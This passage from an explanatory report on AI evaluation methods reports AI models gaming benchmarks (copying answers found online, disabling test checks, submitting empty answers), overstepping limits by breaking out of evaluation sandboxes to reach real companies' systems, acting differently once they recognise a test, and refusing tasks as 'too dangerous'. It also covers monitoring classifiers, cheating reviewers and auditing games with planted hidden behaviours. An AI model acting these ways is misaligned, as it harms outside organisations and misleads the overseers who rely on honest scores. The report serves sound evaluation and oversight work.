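Small trial runs come next. NAAIMES suggests alternating between short debugging runs and larger ones until the configuration works, then starting the full run. This is also the time to run the reference solutions and other cases with known answers. The evaluator can test the logging with a script that issues ten commands, one of which fails. The log should show all ten in order, with the error message from the one that failed.

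### Checking that the environment is sealed

Evaluators usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that this isolation had failed. The company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, across three separate incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

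The tasks were flag-finding exercises. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but machines in the evaluation were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic says several checks could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Neither company had carefully validated every route to the internet before the runs, monitored the logs in real time, or reviewed the transcripts and network records thoroughly enough afterwards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been available for months. The two affected organisations Anthropic reached had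 not noticed the incidents.

Other developers had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes one at Meta to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had inadvertently given Meta's model internet access. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges that some of its environments unintentionally allowed internet access, and says that it has fixed the problems and is still carrying out an audit. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that several leading developers relied on this one company. A mistaken assumption about isolation at a shared tester can therefore affect all of its clients.

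Evaluators can check isolation much as they check a scorer. They try to contact an outside server of their own from every machine the agent might reach, since the agent may move beyond its starting machine during the task. Every attempt should fail. A permitted connection, such as one to a software package repository, should succeed, and a deliberate violation should set off an alarm. Evaluators should also check that invented names don't match real websites, as the name of one fictional target in Anthropic's tests did. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid this problem because nobody can register them on the public internet. The protocol should name who performs these checks, or the developer and the tester may each assume that the other has done them.

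Even a thorough check before the run can miss an unknown vulnerability. In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent reached the internet through one, according to Reuters. Evaluators therefore need live monitoring too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new procedures for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and a classifier that monitors each run. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

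### Choosing which transcripts to read

Broken isolation can also distort the score, because a model with internet access may look up the answers. Evaluators may be able to detect this from the transcripts, but not from the total score. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, from AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and other organisations, set out a method for examining transcripts in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Analysts first define their purpose and organise the transcripts in a database. They then read transcripts by hand and use what they find to design automated scanners and a statistical analysis.

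Reading a random sample of transcripts is a good way to find common problems, but it usually misses rare ones. If the model refuses in 10 per cent of runs, a random sample of 20 transcripts has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one refusal. If it cheats in 0.3 per cent of runs, the same sample has only about a 6 per cent chance of including an example. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest also reading transcripts that look odd, such as failures at a token limit, passes after suspiciously few steps, and runs by a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

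Their worked example used Cybench, a set of 40 flag-finding tasks, each run ten times. The score was unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the failed runs and found that the model had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "not able", but this missed many refusals because models phrased them differently. They turned to a scanner based on a language model, which needs calibrating like any other AI grader. Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking the environment for faults, such as a missing tool, before drawing conclusions about the model.

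Long runs are hard for people to follow even with a scanner's help. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns a transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original record. The links are important because language models write some of the labels, and a reader can check them against the record.

Scanners also benefit from positive controls. After learning of a fourth incident, Anthropic scanned a much larger collection of transcripts, 481 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic reports that the scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but even if the incidents were independent, finding four out of four would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the scan's sensitivity is above about 47 per cent. METR has agreed to investigate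 independently.

### How CAISI looks for cheating

CAISI, a centre within NIST, built a transcript reviewer to search its past evaluations for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the intended task.

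CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a reviewer that uses three language models. Each model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. An average confidence of 5 or more across the three models counts as a detection.

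| Benchmark | How models cheated successfully | Minimum share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the target server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

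People confirmed every successful case, but the tool may have missed others, so these figures are minimums. The averages also hide differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found cases of gaming the tests in only one of the five models, o4-mini, which did so on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1 per cent. A fault that barely changes the average can therefore still affect a close comparison between models.

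Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, for example, but none succeeded. Only o3 and GPT-5 found solutions online, and the newer GPT-5 did so more often. An environment that was secure enough for last year's models may therefore need checking again for this year's.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the team developed the reviewer. The team began with versions that flagged too much, checked their findings by hand, and clarified the rubric where the three models disagreed. The models became much more reliable when the team told them the intended solution.

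The review also revealed problems in CAISI's own instructions. CAISI had told models taking CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. It also hadn't told them that they had to use the specified vulnerability. CAISI's new instructions permit the download and state that crashing the server in another way counts as failure. CAISI also took its coding evaluations offline and limited internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations to package installation and approved sites.

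A transcript can reveal only loopholes that an agent tried to use. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that searches an answer for the correct phrase. If an agent lists every possible answer, the transcript shows whether the scorer marks that response correct. Otherwise, the evaluator has to test for this weakness deliberately.

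### Measuring how much a shortcut inflated the score

A model may find a shortcut without gaining anything from it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an audit called HackDetect that traces a shortcut's effect on the score. The auditor asks whether the set-up exposed an answer or a way to control the scoring ("expose"), whether the agent used it ("exploit"), and whether the resulting score overstates the ability the benchmark is meant to measure ("mislead").

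Suppose someone has left the flag for a network-attack task in a readable file. If the agent never opens the file, there is an exposure but no exploit. If it reads the file but the contents don't influence its submission, the score is not misleading. If it submits the flag from the file and gets the point, there is an exposure, an exploit and a misleading score. A score can also be misleading without any exploit, as when a faulty scorer rewards an empty submission.

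HackDetect first picks out suspicious events from the records of a finished run. An AI judge then checks each event against the task's rules and cites evidence from the transcript, the submission and the scoring record. Software rejects citations to evidence that doesn't exist. A high score or a strange action alone isn't enough for a positive finding.

Where a fair comparison exists, Shao and colleagues also calculate the inflation:

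$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here *S*exploit is the score with the shortcut and *S*intended is the score on the same task without it, for instance after the evaluator closes the loophole and reruns the task. In five cases with a suitable comparison, the gap *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gap came from an empty submission that received full marks. The smallest came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems, where agents often found the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the others.

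The audit covered 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 331 of 494 runs on Frontier Science (67.0 per cent) and 24 of 36 on AutoLab (66.7 per cent). The rate was at most 21.7 per cent in every other group, and zero in five of them. The 494 Frontier Science runs were the passing ones out of 960 attempts, so misleading passes made up about 34 per cent of all attempts. For five other groups, the researchers had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates are weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole.

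The researchers labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs by hand to validate the method. HackDetect found 29 of the 38 cases of copying, a sensitivity of 76 per cent, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. On a different benchmark it matched all 21 human labels. Its error rate therefore seems to vary between benchmarks.

Some shortcuts are hard to recognise even with a complete transcript. In one constructed test, a program had to work out which variables caused which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before effects, and relying on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The submitted code looked ordinary, and only someone who knew how the data had been generated could see that it bypassed the problem.

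### Signs that the model recognised a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and small details can reveal the test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, error messages displayed a file path that included the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later.

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. NAAIMES advises them to report these remarks with the results and discuss how they might affect validity. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unstated recognition remains an open problem. Evaluators who find a cue that could reveal the test can remove it and rerun the same tasks. If the behaviour changes, the cue probably mattered, but if it doesn't, the model may still be responding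 to a different cue.

Models can also wrongly conclude that they are in a test. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 recognised early on that its planned action would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, and this mistaken belief affected what it did.

### Rescoring, rerunning and correcting

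How the evaluator should fix a fault depends on whether it affected the model's work or only the scoring. If a scorer rejected correct flags because of a stray space, the evaluator can fix the rule and rescore the saved submissions. If a tool was missing or the answer was online, the model might have acted differently under the right conditions, so the evaluator needs to rerun the affected tasks. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare. When they are common, it suggests adding a check to the scoring that automatically marks them as failures.

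An evaluation's result can depend mostly on how the evaluator handles violations. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

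| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (95% interval) | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | The model could have solved those tasks honestly |

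METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. No task in METR's set was longer than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are also far beyond anything METR tested.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The standard rule suits someone who wants to know how much honest work the model completed. It is less suitable for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the task properly. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence than any of the three treatments. METR also thinks that prompts and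 the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

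### When the analysis itself changes

Even with every attempt marked correctly, the result depends on the statistical model. METR (2026) explained in March that it had corrected a mistake in its time-horizon calculations. METR models the probability of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The original software included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow.

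The curve falls more slowly when β is lower. If a model succeeds on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50 per cent at 16 hours when β is 1 and at about 23 hours when β is 0.8. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

METR then examined other defensible choices. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Capping the length of every task at eight hours lowered recent estimates by 10 to 15 per cent, and fitting other curves lowered them by up to 35 per cent. Oddly, when METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper.

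Most of these alternatives stayed within the published confidence intervals, which were already wide. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. A useful correction gives the date, the cause and the effect on earlier results, as METR's did.

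### How checks can become a way to choose the result

Each of these choices is defensible, so an evaluator who has seen the result could justify whichever one gives the answer they prefer. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop looking once it seems right.

Suppose the network-attack evaluation has a danger threshold of 15 tasks and the model solves 12. An evaluator who suspects the score is too low reads the 28 failures, finds five refusals and reruns those tasks with a better prompt. The model solves four of them, which raises the total to 16, above the threshold. Another evaluator suspects the score is too high, reads the 12 successes and finds three flags copied from websites, which lowers the total to 9. An evaluator who makes both checks gets 13. Each correction is sound, but checking only the failures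 puts the model above the threshold when checking both failures and successes leaves it below.

The protocol can prevent this by requiring people to check successes as closely as failures. It should state which transcripts people will read, what counts as a shortcut or a refusal, and when they will rescore or rerun a task. The people who classify the transcripts should not know how close the total score is to the threshold. If the evaluation compares several models, every correction has to apply to all of them. The final report can give the score before and after the corrections.

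No protocol can anticipate every way a model might cheat. When a new one turns up, the evaluator should record how the plan changed and why, and publish the result under both the old and new rules.

Readers need a way to confirm that the rules were set before the run. The evaluator can publish the protocol beforehand or deposit it with an outside body. If the protocol contains sensitive details, the evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would change if anyone altered it. The evaluator can later release the protocol, even if only to a few trusted reviewers, so that they can check it against the hash.

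Rules fixed in advance limit the evaluator's freedom to choose a result, but they don't make the measurement informative. METR had a standard rule for handling cheating and still could not obtain a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A protocol should therefore also specify what happens if two reasonable ways of handling cheating give results on opposite sides of the danger threshold. For a release decision, it could require the developer to treat the capability as present until the evaluator has closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks.

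## Do different evaluators get the same result, and can their competence be tested?

Two evaluators can follow the same rules, fixed before the run, and still get different scores. Suppose one reports that a model solved 12 of the 40 network-attack tasks and another reports 18. Before looking for a mistake, they should find out how much the score varies when the same evaluator repeats the run. In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability is the agreement between results that one evaluator gets with the same set-up, and reproducibility is the agreement between results from different evaluators.

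If the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, the number it solves varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 2.9. Two runs would differ by no more than 8 tasks about 95 per cent of the time, so the same evaluator could easily get 12 on one run and 18 on another. If the model instead always solves the same 12 tasks and always fails the other 28, every run gives 12, and a score of 18 needs another explanation. The average is 30 per cent in both cases, so it doesn't show how repeatable the result is.

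For tasks scored as pass or fail, the variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task has two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on task *i* and *p̄* is the average over all *n* tasks. The sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) measures inconsistency on the same task, and the sum of squares measures differences between tasks. Only the inconsistency makes repeated runs disagree. NIST's *New Report* gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, in which models averaged roughly 83 per cent on two tests, one about simple tables and the other about logical validity. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table test, but their performance varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions, the score on the table test would therefore be more repeatable.

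An agent's results can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two open models made ten attempts at each of 79 flag-finding tasks from the Intercode benchmark. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the tasks, and the other did so for 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

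### How often published scores agree

For most published results, nobody can check reproducibility, because only one party has reported a score. *Evaluation Cards* describes an audit of 101,955 public results from 30 organisations, covering 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2 per cent of those pairs, only one party had reported results.

Where several organisations had reported scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9 per cent). That rate does not apply to all repeated evaluations. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2 per cent had a gap above the threshold, but most of these pairs offered no same-metric comparison, since the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of them. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and the gap exceeded the threshold for only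 six.

The threshold also does not account for chance differences between runs. If it means five percentage points, the scores from two runs by the same evaluator on the 40 network-attack tasks would differ by more than that over half the time, assuming a 30 per cent chance of success on every task. On 1,000 questions that a model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, the scores from two runs would differ by more than five points less than 1 per cent of the time.

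Some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Other gaps may come from wrongly matched model names. The audit lists MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9 and 61.8 per cent for "Llama 3.2", but that name covers models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

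Readers can rarely find out why two scores differ. An audit of evaluation records found that, for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the sampling temperature or maximum output length. Every record for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and limits. For the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6 per cent of them on average. The audit draws on leaderboards and community contributions, so it may have missed settings that some evaluators published elsewhere.

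### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Evaluators can trace the cause of a gap between their results if they share their code and logs. In late 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore did this in a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now called NAAIMES. Each institute tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. The model scored 94.8 per cent in the UK's test and 96.4 per cent in the US's, but only 89.9 per cent in Singapore's.

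The teams met weekly and read one another's transcripts. They traced the differences to the rules for extracting the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Correction raised Singapore's score from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent. The original score was believable, so a reader who saw it alone would have had little reason to doubt it. Singapore's team consisted of technical experts at a national institute, and since competent evaluators also make mistakes, this one is weak evidence about their general competence. They had a reason to look for it because there was a second result to compare with theirs.

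The three institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples | 82.7 |

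Here the institutes had deliberately written different prompts, and the US had spent extra time optimising its own. These choices produced a 9.4-point gap, larger than the 6.5-point gap between the US and Singapore on GSM8K before the correction. The size of a gap is therefore not enough to tell whether anyone made a mistake.

A basic prompt is a legitimate choice for measuring how the model performs when someone types a simple question. It becomes a fault if the evaluator concludes that the model cannot do better than 73 per cent, because the US result shows that it can.

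| Cause of a gap | Example | Does it count against an evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Scores of 12 and 18 with the same settings | No, if both reported their uncertainty |
| A mistake in running or scoring | A rule that fails to extract correct answers | Yes, especially if routine checks would have caught it |
| A different purpose | A basic prompt to measure typical use, an optimised one to measure ability | No, if both stated their purpose |
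| Too little effort for the claim | A basic prompt followed by a claim that the model lacks the ability | Yes, even if the score is accurate |
| Mismatched records | Two sizes of a model listed under one name | No, the fault lies with whoever compared the scores |

When two evaluators get different scores, one practical way to find out why is to show both of them all the settings and logs. If one of them then wants to change their score, the difference came from a mistake. If both stand by their scores, their results answer different questions and should be reported side by side.

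### What later joint exercises found

The network's next exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The exercise also compared AI graders with human graders (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Afterwards, participants asked that human graders not see the AI graders' verdicts, and the next exercise put those verdicts on a separate sheet.

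That exercise tested agents and had two parts. In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The three testers agreed on a common baseline for Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Because each then varied different settings, the design is more useful for measuring how much the settings matter than how much the testers differ. In the main statistical analysis, the choice of benchmark mattered most, while changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes. These findings may not carry over to other models.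 McFadyen and colleagues later found that ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on similar tasks.

Evaluators who share a test environment can also reproduce one another's errors. In Intercode's task 7, the agent had to fetch a file from the internet, but its virtual machine could not find the address. Both models failed all ten attempts, although Seah and colleagues could open the file in an ordinary browser. Any institute with the same environment would probably have recorded the same failures, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the result. The prompt for task 79 misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The agents could still have solved many of these tasks another way, so the percentages don't show how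 many failures the faults caused.

Analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same runs. The main statistical analysis found no significant effect of the prompt, but another in the same report concluded that the alternative prompts lowered performance. One model's average on Intercode, for example, fell from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. The report is also inconsistent about temperature. Its detailed analysis found that higher temperatures lowered Model E's performance but not Model F's, while its list of key findings reverses the two models. The data on individual runs support the detailed analysis, because Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15.

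The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and institutes with native speakers graded the results. The graders sometimes disagreed about what counted as harm, for instance when an agent sent a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some graders marked difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others chose a pass or a fail.

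Because different people graded different languages, differences between graders could be mistaken for differences between languages. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the human ones, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Either the AI graders behaved differently in Mandarin, or the human graders may have been unusually lenient. To tell which, the institutes would have needed the same people to grade several languages, or several teams to grade the same outputs. Australia, Japan and South Korea did check Singapore's grades for English. Even so, one model's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian chapter and 60 per cent in the French one. The two chapters may have treated the unassessable cases differently.

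Singapore and South Korea have since jointly tested agents for data leaks during ordinary tasks. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) again warn that automated and human grades may be inconsistent because opinions about a task and its context differ.

### Scoring the evaluators

These exercises helped the institutes improve their methods, but did not assess any institute's competence. Laboratories use proficiency tests for that. An organiser sends every participant the same material, such as a water sample with a known amount of lead. The participants measure it without knowing the answer, and the organiser compares each result with the assigned value, the best available estimate of the true one:

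$$z = \frac{\text{reported value} - \text{assigned value}}{\text{accepted spread}}$$

The accepted spread is the standard deviation that the organiser considers reasonable among competent participants. An absolute *z* of up to 2 is satisfactory, a value between 2 and 3 is a warning, and 3 or more is unsatisfactory. Suppose a model's assigned score is 62 per cent and the accepted spread is 3 points. An evaluator who reports 54 per cent has a *z* of (54 − 62)/3, or about −2.7. This is a warning, and the evaluator should look for a cause.

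A single bad *z*-score isn't enough to judge whether a participant is competent. In the GSM8K comparison, with an assigned value of 96 and an accepted spread of 2, Singapore's team would have failed with a *z* of about −3, then passed easily with a *z* of 0.1 after fixing its code. Organisers therefore learn more from repeated rounds and from how participants respond to a bad result.

Such tests are harder to organise for AI than for water samples, for several reasons. One is that a model's score varies by chance between runs. If a model has a 62 per cent chance of solving each of 40 tasks, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. With an accepted spread of 3 points, an evaluator who made no mistakes would get an unsatisfactory *z* about one time in four. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation to 2.4 points, which makes an unsatisfactory *z* caused by chance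 very rare.

The model may also change between participants' tests. An organiser can avoid this by distributing a fixed copy of an open-weight model, but that doesn't test whether participants can evaluate a closed model behind a provider's safeguards. Test items can also leak, because participants see them and developers may later train models on them, so the organiser needs new items for each round.

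The hardest problem is finding the assigned value. A chemist can add a known amount of lead to clean water, but an ordinary model has no score independent of how someone elicits it. If the organiser of a SQuAD2.0 test had used the UK's 73.3 as the assigned value, with an accepted spread of 3, the US result would have had a *z* of about +3.1, and the evaluator who got the best performance from the model would have failed. Using the participants' average instead doesn't solve this, because most of them may have elicited too little of the model's ability or inherited the same faulty environment.

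Organisers can get round the problem by planting the answer themselves.

| Material sent to participants | Source of the known answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| Saved transcripts, including planted errors | The organiser's record of the errors | Grading |
| An evaluation with faults in its scorer or environment | The list of planted faults | Verification |
| A model with a password-locked capability | Its score with the password | Elicitation |
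| Models with planted bad behaviour, mixed with normal ones | The models' training | Detecting hidden behaviour |

None of these tests shows much about whether an evaluator can choose the right tasks for a new danger, because the organiser chooses the tasks.

### What NIST's blind tests measure

AITE, NIST's programme for testing models on blind data, resembles a proficiency test, but it assesses models, not evaluators. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), some participants provide unpublished datasets with a task, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The initial tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. When the programme started in July 2026, it had results from only one model.

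Keeping the data secret makes it unlikely that a model memorised the answers. Because a single organisation runs everything, differences between evaluators can't distort a comparison between models, but the programme can't measure those differences either. A mistake in NIST's scorer could affect every model's result, and outsiders couldn't repeat the test without the data.

NIST could use the programme as a basis for proficiency tests by giving outside evaluators a fixed model and some of the blind data, then comparing their scores with its own. It would then have to retire those data, since they would no longer be secret. NIST's own score would also need checking before it could serve as the assigned value. The road map does not include such a plan, and its four phases add more datasets, tasks and models.

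### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers have tested auditors more directly with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask others to find it. In one game, four human teams investigated a model that exploited faults in the system used to reward it during training, and hid this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a replica of the model so that others could test their methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Four teams can show that a flaw can be found, but they are too few to separate skill from luck or from differences in access, tools and time.

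AI agents now play such games too. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal in a challenge that human research teams had attempted earlier. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

Testing a method on one planted flaw doesn't show whether the method works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

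The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An AI grader counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
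|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. Prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words, and user sampling makes it write the user's next message. These methods can reveal things the model would conceal in a normal reply.

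### Skill, access and tools

The agent gained nothing from these extra kinds of access when it had to write the prompts itself. Its success rate with text completion rose by more than 20 points when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers. The access was the same, so the improvement came from how the agent used it. Some of the improvement may be due to more testing rather than better prompts, because the helper also ran many prompts at once.

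Access to the model's internals helped less. The easiest models to audit were those trained on documents with the weaker of the two methods for discouraging confession. On these, the five tools that used internal access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on demonstrations, the tools made little difference. Overall, the agent was less successful with steering towards honesty than with chat alone.

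Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the agent find the answer. They say this can happen because the agent uses the tool too little, confuses signal with noise, or fails to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Human evaluators could have the same weaknesses, and training might reduce them. But the auditor in these experiments was one AI model, so the success rates don't show how people would perform with the same tools.

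The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on demonstrations. A team given an easier model could therefore look far more skilled than an equally good team given a harder one.

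The results also depended on the kind of behaviour planted. Some audits used summaries from Petri, another AI auditing agent, which had already held test conversations with each model. With these summaries, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare less often with the summaries (37 audits) than with chat alone (60). A proficiency test with one planted behaviour could therefore rank two evaluators in the wrong order.

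All 56 models had a flaw to find, and wrong guesses were not penalized. The success rate therefore measures sensitivity, and an auditor who suspected every model of ten common flaws could do quite well. A test of human evaluators should also include normal models and count false accusations.

The auditing experiments and the institutes' SQuAD2.0 results show that the way someone tests a model can change the result a great deal. They don't show whether an evaluator's training or credentials also affect it, because the joint exercises compared set-ups and AuditBench compared tools. *What Users Cannot See* comes closer by comparing expert and lay raters, but those raters graded only finished replies, which is a small part of an evaluator's work.

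A direct study would give trained and untrained evaluators the same models, tools and time, and assign the models at random so that neither group got the easier ones. It would also need far more than four teams. If training raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent, as the best tool did in AuditBench, the researchers would need about 75 independent audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the benefit were smaller.

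## Which laws and standards require evaluator qualifications to be documented?

The report on the network-attack evaluation does not identify the people who chose the tasks, wrote the prompts and graded the attack plans. Few rules would have required the evaluator to name them or describe their training. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, has the most detailed requirements for staff records. The laws and standards written for AI are newer, and most are more specific about procedures than about the people who carry them out.

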